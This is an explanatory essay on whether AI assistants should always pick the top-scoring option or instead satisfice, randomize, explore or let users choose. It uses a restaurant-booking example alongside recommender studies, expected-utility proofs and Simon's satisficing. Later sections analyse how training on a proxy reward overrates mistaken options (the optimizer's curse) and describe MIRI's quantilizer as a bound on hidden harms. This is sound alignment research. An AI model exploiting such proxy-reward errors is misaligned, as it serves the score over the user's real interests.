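# Should AI assistants leave room for chance and unoptimized choice?

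## What an assistant optimizes, and four ways it could hold back

AI assistants are programs, most now built on large language models, that answer people's requests and increasingly carry out tasks for them. People often ask for help with choices such as which film to watch, which earbuds to buy or where to eat. An assistant usually estimates how much the user would like each option and suggests the one with the highest estimate. Whether a well-designed assistant should always do this is a question about AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as the people they serve would want. An assistant could instead settle for an option that is good enough, pick at random, steer the user towards something unfamiliar, or leave the choice to the user.

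The question mattered less while a person made the final choice. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman et al., 2026) sums up two decades of this arrangement as "recommender systems optimize, and users evaluate". The software ranked films or songs, and a person looked through the list. Agents that act for a user can choose without the user reviewing the options. ChatGPT now finds and books restaurant tables inside a chat (Komando, *ChatGPT can book restaurant reservations for you*, 2026). A rival service from Zest Maps suggests and books restaurants by text message and can draw on up to two years of a user's dining history (Laguilles, *Zest launches AI restaurant concierge for group chats*, 2026).

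### From a user's data to a booking

Suppose an assistant books one user's dinner every Friday. It has scored four restaurants out of 100 for how much the user will enjoy them: A gets 90, B 88, C 86 and D 60. A fifth restaurant, E, is untried and has no score.

The scores rest on inferred preferences, meaning what an assistant estimates a user wants from past choices, stated wishes and data about similar people. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, a study of the film-recommendation site MovieLens, write a person's rating of an item as a sum of four parts:

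y = q + μ + τ + ε

Here q is the item's common appeal, μ is how generously this person rates in general, τ is the match between this person and this item, and ε is the effect of chance circumstances, such as the mood and the company that evening. Nobody can forecast ε, and μ adds the same amount to every restaurant on one user's list, so it cannot change their order. An assistant can therefore rank A above B only by estimating q and τ. Averages over many diners give a decent estimate of q. For τ, recommenders mostly rely on collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's tastes from those of many others. One version gives each person and each item a list of numbers and predicts a good match when the two lists align. Another uses the person's ratings of similar items.

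An assistant built on a language model may not use such a formula. But as Reusens, Goethals and Martens point out in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), it still never observes what the user truly prefers. It relies on proxies: the prompt, earlier conversations, past behaviour and any available demographic information. Either way, the assistant ends up with a ranking of the options, and in the classical economic model it should then choose the best one the budget allows. The dispute is over this last step, called maximizing.

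Training pushes language models towards choosing the top-scoring option even when nobody has written a rule telling them to. Developers commonly fit a reward model, which scores outputs as people would, and then adjust the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting from the model they started with. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the solution: the new probability of an output is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. We can apply this to the restaurants, using their scores as rewards and a starting model equally likely to name A, B, C or D. With λ at 10, the trained model names A about 39% of the time, B 32%, C 26% and D 2%. With a weaker penalty, λ at 1, A's share rises to 87%, even though it scores only two points more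 than B.

Training that only maximizes expected reward tends to favor one option even when several are equally good. Sinha, Elango and Liu explain why in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The push each outcome receives is its current probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose two restaurants tie at 90 and D scores 60, and the model starts by naming them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The average reward is 84, so both tied restaurants have an advantage of 6, but the first gets a push of 3.0 and the second a push of 1.8. The first becomes more likely, which makes its next push larger. In a test on a grid with four equally rewarded peaks, a standard training algorithm put most of its probability on one of them. Developers moderate this effect with drift penalties, early stopping and some randomness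 in the output. According to Sinha and colleagues, these measures counteract the collapse without removing its cause.

### Why the scores are only estimates

A score of 90 is a guess, though it looks like a measurement. It is based largely on past choices, which reveal less than they seem to.

The clearest evidence concerns how people predict what others like. *Choice Set Size Neglect in Predicting Others' Preferences* (Hu, Moon and VanEpps, 2026) reports six preregistered experiments with 10,092 American adults. In the first, according to Chicago Booth, participants read a scenario about ordering a side dish from a menu of two or six options. Some chose for themselves and rated how much they liked their choice. Others saw someone else's choice and predicted how much that person would like it.

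Diners should, on average, like their pick more when they choose it from a longer menu. If a diner's liking for a dish is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, the better of two dishes will average 67 and the best of six will average 86. People who chose for themselves did report liking their pick more when it came from the longer menu, but observers treated a choice from two options much like a choice from six, according to Misbach's account in *Choice Context Matters* (2026). The error shrank when participants considered several menu sizes at once, when the experimenters described the task as ranking rather than choosing, and when participants had to recall the number of options before they answered. So people seem to understand the effect of menu size but fail to think of it.

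These experiments didn't test software, and a program can avoid the mistake if it stores the available options alongside each choice. But a list of past bookings doesn't include those options. If the user booked A six times, always late on a Friday afternoon when the only other free table was at D, the record would show only that the user prefers A to D, even though it would look like a strong preference for A.

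Click data has other errors too. Users click by accident, and they click on items because they are near the top of the page, and both kinds of click are recorded as if they were preferences. *When Recommendation Denoising Meets Popularity Bias* (2026) aims to correct this. Asking users directly helps less than one might hope. *The Small Subset Effect in Preference Elicitation* reports that people asked to tick what they like on a list typically tick 20 to 40% of the items, whatever they are. A list of ten cuisines would therefore yield two to four favourites, and a list of thirty would yield six to twelve. Users also may not know what they like. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who starts out ignorant of their own tastes and estimates them from what they have consumed so far. A diner like that can't reliably estimate how much they would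 like E, and the assistant has no score for it either.

Chen and colleagues give some idea of how large the errors are. MovieLens had asked members to guess how they would rate films they had not seen, and the researchers found 551 guesses that members followed with a real rating at least a day later. Among the hundred films the site ranked highest for a member, its predictions put pairs of films in the right order 56% of the time, compared with 70% for the members' own guesses and 50% for chance. Films the site predicted at five stars averaged 3.8, slightly below those it predicted at four and a half.

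MovieLens is a non-commercial site run by a university lab. The recommenders that the researchers trained themselves did considerably better, ordering about 65% of those pairs correctly, which is close to the members' own record. The most accurate of them missed the later rating by 0.72 stars on average, or roughly 14 points on a 100-point scale. The sample is small, and errors in predicting restaurant ratings may differ from errors for films. But if the Friday scores are off by a similar amount, the four-point gap between A and C means very little, while the 26-point gap between C and D means a good deal.

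Because A is only a shaky best guess, the user can expect to lose little by choosing B or C instead, so even a modest reason for choosing one of them might be enough. The uncertainty alone is not a reason to eat elsewhere, since A is still the best guess.

### Five policies for one Friday

| Policy | What happens on Fridays | Average estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize | The assistant books A every week | 90 |
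| Satisfice at 85 | The assistant books whichever of A, B and C it finds first | 86 to 90, depending on the order of search |
| Randomize | The assistant draws among A, B and C with equal chances | 88 |
| Seek serendipity | The assistant usually books A and sometimes E | Unknown, since E has no score |
| Stand aside | The user picks from an unranked list of all five | Depends on the user |

Satisficing is the economist Herbert Simon's term for searching until an option meets a set standard, called the aspiration level, and then stopping. Here the aspiration level is 85. A satisficer that looks at D first will reject it and keep searching, but one that looks at C first will book C without learning that A scores four points more. The usual justification is that the likely improvement from searching further isn't worth the extra time and effort. Satisficing isn't meant to provide variety. If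 the assistant goes through the same directory in the same order each week, it will book the same restaurant each week.

Randomizing means letting a chance device with known probabilities decide. In the long run, an equal draw among A, B and C could produce the same mix of dinners as a satisficer that searches in random order, but the satisficer stops at the first acceptable option, while the randomizer compares the options first. If it finds three that are too close to separate, or three restaurateurs with equally good claims to the business, it draws among them instead of choosing on a two-point difference.

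Serendipity is finding something valuable that one was not looking for. An assistant can introduce the user to E, but it can't guarantee serendipity, because E may turn out to be dreadful. It could pick E deliberately, without using chance, because E is the restaurant least like anything in the user's history. This policy overlaps with exploration, which means trying an uncertain option partly to learn how good it is. A maximizer that plans for a year of Fridays has a reason to try E once, because if E scored 95, the user would benefit for months. Someone who values serendipity may want the user to keep encountering unfamiliar places even when what the assistant would learn no longer justifies trying them.

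Standing aside changes who chooses. If the user reads down the list and picks A, the dinner is the one the maximizer would have booked, but the choice is still unoptimized because the assistant neither ranked nor filtered the options. One reason to stand aside is that users can know things about themselves that the data lacks, as MovieLens members did. Another is that people form some preferences partly by looking through the options. Abdollahpouri and colleagues class "What should I watch tonight?" as a poor candidate for delegation for this reason, and because no machine can verify enjoyment, even though the stakes are low. Friday dinner is probably similar. However, standing aside requires effort that users often decline to make. MovieLens members left 98.8% of the three million prompts they were shown unanswered. An unranked list also has to appear in some order, and whatever is at the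 top will attract extra clicks.

We can therefore infer almost nothing about the policy behind a booking at C. A satisficer may have found C first, a random draw may have picked it, or the user may have felt like going there. A maximizer could also have booked it if A and B were full.

For the same reason, varied recommendations need not be random. Suppose the user tires of repetition, so that any restaurant loses eight points in the week after a visit. The maximizer then alternates predictably between A and B. It also gives different recommendations to users with different profiles. Nor does randomness guarantee variety. If the assistant draws among three restaurants with equal odds, there is a one-in-nine chance that it will pick the same restaurant for any three consecutive Fridays. Developers can also make a language model's output less predictable by raising a setting called temperature,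 so an assistant may book B one week only because of sampling noise. This is a kind of chance, but nobody chose the odds with restaurants or diners in mind, and it would be odd to defend the result as a fair draw.

### What holding back would be for

An assistant could have three kinds of reason for passing over its top-scoring option. People who agree about what it should do on Friday may disagree about which kind applies.

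Holding back could serve the user better, because the scores are unreliable, searching takes time and effort, tastes change, and E might be wonderful. If this is the reason, evidence about how satisfied users end up can settle whether the assistant should hold back, and much of the case for doing so would disappear if the assistant's estimates became perfect.

Holding back could be a duty to other people. Restaurateurs have a stake in where assistants send their users, as do other diners who want a table at A. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reports that British restaurants are already struggling to manage automated requests. If thousands of assistants put A two points ahead of B, A fills up and B sits half empty. Reusens and colleagues cite early evidence that AI agents choose more uniformly than people. Some of those affected may have a claim,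 meaning a reason owed to a particular person for that person to receive a good. Satisfying the user or scoring the restaurants more accurately would not meet such a claim.

Holding back could also be valuable in itself. The idea is that it is good for some of a person's life to depend on luck or their own unaided choices, even if their dinners are slightly worse and no one else benefits. This reason would still apply if the assistant's estimates were perfect, which makes it harder to test and easier to assert than the other two.

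There are four positions on these reasons. The first is that an assistant should always choose the option with the highest estimated value, and that the estimate should include any sound reason for variety or fairness. Defenders of satisficing hold that the assistant should stop at the first option that meets the user's aspiration level, because the losses or risks of searching for the best option outweigh the gains. Defenders of lotteries hold that when options or claims are close to equal, a random draw is the honest and fair way to decide among them. Defenders of serendipity and self-directed choice hold that an assistant should protect people's chances to find things they weren't looking for and to choose for themselves, even if this somewhat lowers their expected enjoyment.

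## The case for always choosing the best option

Defenders of maximizing first point out that, mathematically, an assistant can't raise a user's expected enjoyment by leaving the choice to chance. They add that a maximizer will stop searching early, vary the menu and try new places anyway, provided its scores count everything the user cares about.

### Why a draw cannot beat the best option

The arithmetic comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Its rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as a weighted average of the utilities of the act's possible outcomes. A's score of 90 is such an average over the good and bad evenings the user might have there.

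A draw among restaurants is one more act with several possible outcomes. If the assistant books restaurant i with probability rᵢ, and that restaurant scores Vᵢ, then

value of the draw = r₁V₁ + r₂V₂ + … + rₙVₙ

The expected score of a random draw is the average of the restaurants' scores, weighted by their probabilities, so it can't exceed the top score. It equals the top score only when every restaurant that could be drawn ties for first place.

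An equal draw among A, B and C is worth (90 + 88 + 86)/3 = 88, two points less than booking A. Adding D on equal terms lowers the value to 81. A draw that gives A an 80% chance and B and C 10% each is worth 89.4, and shifting more probability to A keeps raising the value until A is certain, at 90.

The Bayesian argument against randomization, as Icard (2019) presents it in *Why Be Random?*, permits a coin toss between options of equal value but never requires one. Zollman (2020) points out in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* that tossing a coin doesn't reduce the number of tied options. If A and B tie, a 50:50 draw between them ties with both, and so does a 60:40 draw. Zollman also notes that anyone who strictly prefers a draw to one of its possible results is in an awkward position, because they will want to toss the coin again if the draw produces that result.

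A participant in the LessWrong discussion *the weighted majority algorithm* pointed out that the argument guarantees that some definite choice is at least as good as a random draw, but one still has to find that choice. An assistant with a ranked list has already found it, if the ranking is sound.

### What the score has to include

Many complaints about maximizers are really about scores that leave something out, such as the effort of searching. Suppose that looking up another restaurant is as bad for the user as losing one point of enjoyment, and that an unexamined restaurant is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100. If the best restaurant found so far scores s, another lookup will improve on it by (100 − s)²/200 points on average. If the best so far is D, that is 8 points, and the assistant should keep looking. If it is C, the average improvement is 0.98 points, slightly less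 than the point lost by looking, so the assistant should stop.

This maximizer therefore books C without learning about A, just as a satisficer with an aspiration level of 86 would. But it calculated its stopping point from how much each lookup subtracts from its score. If a lookup subtracted a tenth of a point, the stopping point would rise to about 95.5. Software makes lookups faster and easier, so this reason for stopping early is weaker for an assistant than for a person with a phone book.

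The score includes boredom in the same way. With the earlier eight-point penalty for returning the next week, booking A every Friday scores 82 from the second week on, while alternating between A and B scores 89.

One reason to try E is to learn how good it is. Suppose E has a one-in-five chance of scoring 95 and would otherwise score 60. Its expected score is 67, which is 23 points lower than A's. If one visit is enough to reveal E's score, each later Friday gains one point on average, because there is a one-in-five chance that E is five points better than A. The visit is therefore worthwhile if the user has more than 23 Fridays left after it. Over a full year, the expected net gain is 28 points. On the user's last Friday in town, the assistant should book A, because there are no later Fridays on which to use what it would learn about E.

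### How chance can serve a maximizer

One dinner usually doesn't provide enough evidence to decide, although it does in the E example, so the assistant has to keep choosing whether to gather more. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. The chooser repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it picked.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is a popular way to handle such problems. Take just A and E, and record only whether the user liked each dinner. The user has liked eight of ten dinners at A and has never been to E. If the assistant began by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, its estimate for A now averages 75%, with most other rates looking unlikely. Its estimate for E averages 50% and still covers the whole range. An assistant that simply picks the higher average will never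 book E. With Thompson sampling, it does the following:

1. It draws one plausible success rate for A and one for E, each in proportion to how likely that rate is on the evidence so far.
2. It books the restaurant with the higher draw.
3. It records whether the user liked the dinner and updates that restaurant's range.
4. It repeats the procedure the next Friday.

The chance of booking E then depends on how previous visits went:

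| Record at E so far | Chance of booking E next |
|---|---|
| No visits | 25% |
| One dinner, liked | 42% |
| Two dinners, both liked | 55% |
| One dinner, disliked | 8% |
| Two dinners, both disliked | 3% |

Each percentage is the probability that E is the better restaurant, given the evidence so far. The assistant experiments often while it has little evidence and rarely once the answer is clear.

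This doesn't contradict the proof. The draw lowers expected enjoyment somewhat on any single Friday, but the information it provides makes up for that later. Exploration also doesn't strictly need chance. An assistant that could evaluate every possible plan for the year would find one at least as good as any random procedure. A common alternative to random draws, called the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate and picks the highest total. Engineers use Thompson sampling because it is easy to compute and, according to *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023), tends to perform better than upper confidence bounds in practice. A maximizer can use random draws for these reasons without valuing chance itself.

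Exploration can also be wasteful, and engineers are still reducing the waste. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes an online test of how to handle a new option added to a set already being compared. The existing system started learning again from scratch and used 64.1% of its displays on options that eventually lost. A version that kept what it had learned used 50.6%, and its engagement measure rose by about 0.2%.

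Icard identifies limited memory as a stronger reason to randomize, one that applies even to an agent that can work out the best action without effort. In the Friday dinner example, suppose the user still tires of repetition, but the assistant keeps no record of its bookings and can't tell one Friday from the next. It must then follow the same rule every week. The best rule that names a single restaurant is to book A, which scores 82. An equal draw among A, B and C averages 88 minus an eight-point penalty one week in three, or about 85.3, so the draw beats every fixed choice. But an assistant that remembers last week's booking gets 89, so a maximizer would prefer fixing the memory to randomizing.

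### Varied lists without chance

An assistant that offers a shortlist has another reason to vary its suggestions. *Reconciling the Accuracy-Diversity Trade-off in Recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that people can use only a few of the items a system recommends. A diner eats at one restaurant, so the list only needs to contain one place the diner likes, even if they dislike the rest.

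In their basic model, the user is in the mood for one type of item at a time, and is in the mood for type t with probability pₜ. The user then likes each item of that type with probability q, independently of the others, and likes nothing of any other type. If the list has nₜ items of type t, the probability that the user likes at least one item is

U = 1 − Σ pₜ(1 − q)^(nₜ)

Suppose a user wants Italian food with probability 60% and Thai with probability 40%, and the assistant can suggest two restaurants. The user will like only restaurants that serve the cuisine they want, each with independent probability q. If the assistant suggests two Italian restaurants, the probability that the user likes at least one is 0.6(2q − q²). If it suggests one of each, the probability is 0.6q + 0.4q = q. The mixed list is better whenever q is above one third.

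| Chance of liking a restaurant of the right type | Two Italian | One Italian, one Thai |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.6% | 20% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% |
| 80% | 57.6% | 80% |

A second Italian suggestion is worth more than a Thai one when q is low, because the first will probably fail even if the user wants Italian. When q is high, the second Italian suggestion is mostly redundant. A recommender that maximized accuracy, meaning the expected share of listed items the user likes, would list two Italian restaurants at any value of q, because 0.6q is more than 0.5q.

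The contrast is larger on longer lists. Peng and colleagues prove that if q is the same for every type, the best list approaches equal numbers of each type as it grows, even when the user wants one type much more often. With 60:40 tastes and q at one half, the best list of any length needs at most one extra Italian restaurant. If q differs between types, the less reliable type should get more space. Peng and colleagues use this to explain why supermarkets give ice cream more shelf space than milk, even though shoppers buy milk more often. Almost any milk will satisfy a shopper, but a particular flavour of ice cream may not.

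They also tested the idea on data from the book site Goodreads. For 206 readers, they compared lists that maximized accuracy with lists that included a book similar to each of ten books from the reader's history. The varied lists were less accurate on average, but the best book on them was a better match.

None of this variety involves chance, since the same odds always produce the same list. The variety also depends on the user consuming only a small part of the list. In one simulation with 70:30 tastes and ten slots, the best list had six items of the favoured type when the user could consume one item, but all ten when the user could consume five. The result supports varied shortlists much better than varied bookings, because an assistant that books a table by itself has only one slot to fill. In the model, it should choose Italian every time unless it can find out what the user feels like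 eating.

### Trials of exploration in large recommenders

Several companies have run large experiments on whether exploration helps in practice. They mostly used measures of engagement, such as watch time, which are only a rough guide to enjoyment.

*Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, a 2021 paper by Chen, Wang and colleagues, compared two ways of increasing exploration in a Google recommender. One made the system's output more random. The other quadrupled the training reward when a recommendation revealed an interest the user hadn't shown in the previous week. At similar levels of variety, extra randomness did not significantly improve the platform's measure of user enjoyment, and the stronger randomness setting did slightly worse. The reward for discovered interests improved that measure over six weeks and brought users back on more days. This is close to the ideal result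 for someone who favors always choosing the best option, because the benefit came from directed exploration and not from randomness or variety as such.

Su and colleagues tested how a video catalogue changes when one group's feed reserves some slots for new and little-watched videos. An ordinary experiment can't measure this, because both groups of users draw on the same catalogue and a video discovered in one group soon appears in the other. They therefore divided the videos as well as the users, so that, for example, 5% of users explored their own 5% of the catalogue. Once a video had received a set number of positive responses, it was no longer eligible for the reserved slots. In the exploring group, 119% more videos went on to receive over 100 further positive responses within a week. Over three months, about 50% more videos passed much higher thresholds, from ten thousand responses to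 ten million.

In a separate four-week test, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users and found that the number of satisfied daily users fell, and that the loss grew over time. They then ran a form of Thompson sampling for six weeks, replacing each video's predicted score with a random draw from its plausible range. Users responded positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users rose. Satisfaction here was a prediction from a model of survey answers.

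Not every trial found such benefits. *PIE* (2023) reports a four-week test on Facebook Watch in which exploration led users to form more strong connections with video creators but had no significant effect on viewing or retention. Su and colleagues warn that ordinary short tests of exploration often show neutral or negative results, because the drawbacks appear before the benefits. Much of the benefit they found also goes to other people, because when one viewer sits through an unpromising video, the system learns something it can use for everyone. An assistant that works for only one user would have less reason to explore than a platform does.

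Recent systems use language models to decide what to explore. *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (2025) reports gains in novelty, diversity and user satisfaction from a live trial on a short-video platform. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports recommendations that were newer to users and better than those of existing models.

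*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent figures. A language model summarized each user's interests and proposed related new ones. At each request, the system picked one known interest and one new interest at random and looked for matching videos. After more than 30 days, watch time and the number of topics users engaged with were each 0.04% higher than in the control group. These effects are tiny but statistically significant, and they are large in total on a platform with billions of users.

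Users saw videos from the new interests 41% less often than videos from known interests, but were 13.6% more likely to watch the ones they saw. Wang and colleagues infer that the ranking software ranks unfamiliar videos too low. That may be right, but the software may also have shown only the strongest unfamiliar videos, which would raise the share that users watched. The trial also can't show that random picking helped, because the control group had no interest summaries. A fairer test of chance would compare a random pick with the top-scoring interest from the same summary.

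A randomized experiment on a large Chinese short-video platform raises a more serious problem. In spring 2022, the platform tried to get people off the app at night by boosting short videos between 1 and 5 a.m. in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analyzed 200,000 users in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. Each user got at most one boosted video, and the boost raised the share of users who received a reminder from 2.3% to 18.5%. Late-night use in the treated group went up by 14.75% during the campaign and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks afterwards.

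Luo and colleagues attribute this to forced exploration. The reminders revealed that some users liked celebrity videos more than the recommender had estimated, and it then showed them more celebrity entertainment, games and anime and fewer videos about books. The exploration worked very well, since a single unfamiliar video helped correct the recommender's estimates. But the correction helped it keep people watching, in a campaign meant to help them sleep. A maximizer can reply that the platform should have included sleep in the score. Still, better exploration doesn't fix a bad objective, and may make an assistant more effective at pursuing it.

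### What the proof takes for granted

The argument against drawing lots assumes that the scores are right. A is still the best guess if the errors are random, but it may not be if they are systematic. Defenders of satisficing deny that the scores are right, partly because searching hard for the top score tends to find options whose scores are too high.

An assistant may also be unable to settle on a single score for each option. Zollman discusses choosers who can only put a probability within a range and who judge each option by its worst expected value across that range. Suppose the chance that the user wants Italian food rather than Thai is between 30% and 70%, and that dinner is worth 90 if the cuisine is right and 50 if it is wrong. Booking either cuisine has a worst expected value of 62, while flipping a fair coin to choose between them has an expected value of 70 whatever the true probability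 is. The rule therefore ranks the coin flip strictly higher. But once the coin has picked Italian, the worst expected value is 62 again, and the assistant would prefer not to have seen the result. That is a good reason to doubt the rule, though it doesn't give the assistant a precise probability to use instead.

The proof also assumes that only outcomes matter, so dinner at C has the same value whether it was chosen by the assistant, by a coin flip or by the user, who happened to find it. Defenders of lotteries disagree when several people have a claim to the same good, because they think each is owed a fair chance. Defenders of serendipity and self-directed choice also disagree, because they think finding or choosing C oneself can be worth more than being sent there. *Atsitiktiniai sprendimai kaip racionalūs sprendimai* ("Random decisions as rational decisions"), an article in the philosophy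 journal *Problemos*, also challenges the assumption, arguing that a random choice can be uniquely rational because it reduces regret.

Maximizers can add any of these considerations to the score. If a draw spares the user three points of regret, the equal draw among A, B and C is worth 91 and beats A. But the draw's value is then no longer the average of the values of its results, so the proof no longer applies. "Always choose the best option" also becomes compatible with drawing lots, or with leaving the user alone, whenever those count as best. The principle survives, but it is now little help in deciding what an assistant should do on Friday. That depends on how many points fairness or self-direction deserves, which the assistant can't learn from a list of past bookings.

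Finally, the proof assumes that each user's choice has no effect on anyone else's. Icard's counterexample is rock-paper-scissors, where the best strategy against an opponent who learns your strategy before moving is to choose each move at random with equal probability. Defenders of lotteries reject the assumption for restaurants too, because assistants that share the same scores will crowd their users into A. These assistants need some way to choose differently from one another, and a random draw is one that requires no communication.

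## The case for settling for good enough

The argument for satisficing began with the limits on what a chooser can know. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon observed that the classical theory requires a chooser to foresee the possible outcomes of every option and rank them all on one scale. He found no evidence that people do this in complicated choices, and proposed a simpler procedure. The chooser sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, looks for an option that leads only to satisfactory ones, and takes it.

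Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 or more as an acceptable price. Simon argued that this can be reasonable even if the seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the seller may never get to compare those two prices. Extra money may also matter so little above a certain point that sorting prices into acceptable and unacceptable is a fair approximation. Settling for good enough can also leave far fewer options to examine. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game can go about 10²⁴ ways, but by looking only for clearly winning positions he cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than a hundred.

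A year later, Simon asked in a paper how simply a creature could choose and still produce the adaptive behaviour we observe. The paper introduced the word "satisficing" and described an organism with very limited abilities that survives by using a simple, well-adapted rule.

### Stopping without knowing the odds

A maximizer can also stop early, but the previous section's stopping point of 86 depended on knowing that an unexamined restaurant was equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100. If the city's restaurants actually range from 0 to 90, the right stopping point is about 77, which takes seven lookups on average to reach. An assistant that holds out for 86 will need an average of 22 or 23 lookups. After subtracting one point for each lookup, it ends up about 11 points worse off.

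Simon had noticed the same problem with the house. To calculate the best acceptance price, the seller needs to know almost everything about the offers still to come. Simon suggested that a real seller starts with a high price and gradually adjusts it as offers come in. An assistant could likewise start with an aspiration level of 95 and lower it by five points after every five options that fall short. It would rarely stop at the ideal point, but it wouldn't keep searching for a restaurant better than any that exists.

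*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) traces two research traditions back to Simon. One studies choices under risk, where the chooser knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Satisficing usually does worse than the best strategy here, but sometimes the best strategy is itself a satisficing rule. For example, if restaurants appear one at a time in random order and the assistant can't go back, it has the best chance of picking the top restaurant if it skips the first 37% and then picks the first one that is better than all of those.

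The other tradition studies decisions where nobody can list everything that might happen, and problems too large to solve exactly. Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory much of its modern form, gave planning a picnic as an example of a decision outside the theory's scope. Artinger and colleagues argue that simple rules can do better than complex ones in such cases. One rule predicts that customers will buy again if they have bought something within a set number of days. Across 60 datasets, it was the best single strategy, outperforming machine-learning methods that used much more information. In another comparison covering 20 datasets, multiple regression fitted the known cases better, but a rule that decides on a single telling attribute was more accurate on new ones. Complex methods have more quantities to estimate, which creates more chances to fit noise instead of a real pattern.

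The survey's most famous example is Allan Lichtman's checklist of thirteen yes-or-no questions, which by the survey's account had correctly predicted every American presidential election since 1984. In 2024, however, Lichtman wrongly predicted that Kamala Harris would win. A bigger problem is that most of this evidence concerns prediction. An assistant could score restaurants with a very simple rule and still book the one with the top score. The survey's study of used-car dealers comes closer to satisficing in Simon's sense. Nearly all the dealers set a high initial price and lower it at fixed intervals until the car sells, and they wait less between cuts where there are more dealers and buyers. This suggests that the rule suits the market, but it doesn't show how much money dealers would make with a different one.

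Simon's argument also matters less for Friday dinner than for buying a house. The assistant has already scored A, B, C and D, so stopping at C would save it no effort.

### Declining a better option that is free

The philosopher Michael Slote defended a bolder claim in the 1980s, that it can be reasonable for someone to take less than the best even when they know a better option is available and it requires no extra effort. He describes someone who has had a good lunch and turns down a snack they would enjoy, simply because they are content as they are. Slote considers this reasonable regardless of how seeking the best affects a person's happiness. He extended the claim to morality with the case of a hotel manager who lets a poor family whose car has broken down stay in a cabin for free. Slote thinks she does nothing wrong by choosing the first suitable cabin on her list without checking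 whether a nicer one is available.

Philip Pettit replied that satisficing makes sense when searching for options, but not when choosing between options one has already compared. Whatever makes C preferable to D, such as better food, also makes A preferable to C. A person who still picks C needs another reason, and if they have one, such as disliking A's owner, A wasn't better overall. The hotel manager hasn't compared the cabins, so Pettit's objection applies to her only if she knows of a better one.

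Ben Bradley raised a different problem in 2006. A rule that permits any good enough outcome also seems to permit preventing a better one. Suppose the user already has a table at A. An assistant with an aspiration level of 85 could cancel it and book C, which scores 86, and still meet the standard. Few users would accept that as a reason for the switch.

Slote's defence is more convincing for people choosing for themselves than for agents acting for someone else. A diner may turn down four points of enjoyment out of contentment, but an assistant that does so without being asked gives up something that belongs to the diner. Pettit seems right that the assistant should book A if it really is four points better and just as easy to book, but the stronger case for restraint is that A may not really be better.

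### Why the top score tends to be too high

Suppose three restaurants are each worth 80 points, and the assistant's score for each is equally likely to be ten points too high or ten points too low. The top score will be 90 unless all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight, so it averages 87.5 even though every restaurant is worth 80. Each restaurant's score is right on average, but picking the highest score favours restaurants with positive errors. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

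In this example, the curse leads only to disappointment, because the user would have done no better elsewhere. A careful maximizer can also correct for it by moving each score towards the average, and moving it further when there is less evidence for it. If the evidence is equally good for every restaurant, the correction doesn't change their order, and the top-scoring one is still the best bet.

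The harm comes from a large error that the assistant doesn't know about. Suppose A has bought fake reviews, and its score of 90 should be 70. An error like this at D would do little damage, because D would still be last. At A, it determines the booking. Here is what happens under the training formula and starting model from the first section:

| How the assistant chooses | Average score it expects | Average true value |
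|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 81 | 76 |
| Trained with a strong drift penalty (λ = 10) | 87.7 | 79.8 |
| Trained with a weak drift penalty (λ = 1) | 89.7 | 72.4 |
| Always books the top score | 90 | 70 |
| Satisfices at 85, searching in random order | 88 | 81.3 |

Some training helps, mainly because it steers the model away from D. More training makes the dinners worse than they were with no training, even though the expected score keeps rising. The satisficer does best here because it still ends up at B or C two times out of three.

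Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a general version of this for language models. Developers train on a reward that is only a proxy for what people want. The gap between training on the proxy and training on a perfect reward grows with the proxy's errors and as the drift penalty weakens. They also show that maximizers can narrow this gap by averaging the scores of several reward models. Under mild assumptions, the gap shrinks at a rate of one over the square root of the number of models, so four models would roughly halve it. But averaging cancels only errors that differ between models, so models that all learned from the same fake reviews will still overrate A.

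### Picking at random from the best tenth

A satisficer isn't guaranteed to avoid A either. An assistant told to find something scoring at least 85 can still book the top-scoring option every time. It could also hand the job to a maximizer, whose choice will score at least 85 if any option does.

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more cautious design called the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action in ordinary behaviour, such as the bookings people typically make. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution. When q is 1, it imitates ordinary behaviour, and as q approaches zero, it becomes more like a maximizer.

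Restricting the choice to a tenth of ordinary behaviour can make any one action at most ten times as likely as before. In general,

probability that the quantilizer picks an action ≤ γ(action)/q

Multiplying each probability by the action's hidden cost and adding up gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of ordinary behaviour

The bound covers any harm that the utility score leaves out, and it holds even if no one knows which actions are harmful. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the bound as ten times the harm from relying on the base distribution when q = 0.1, and a hundred times when q = 0.01.

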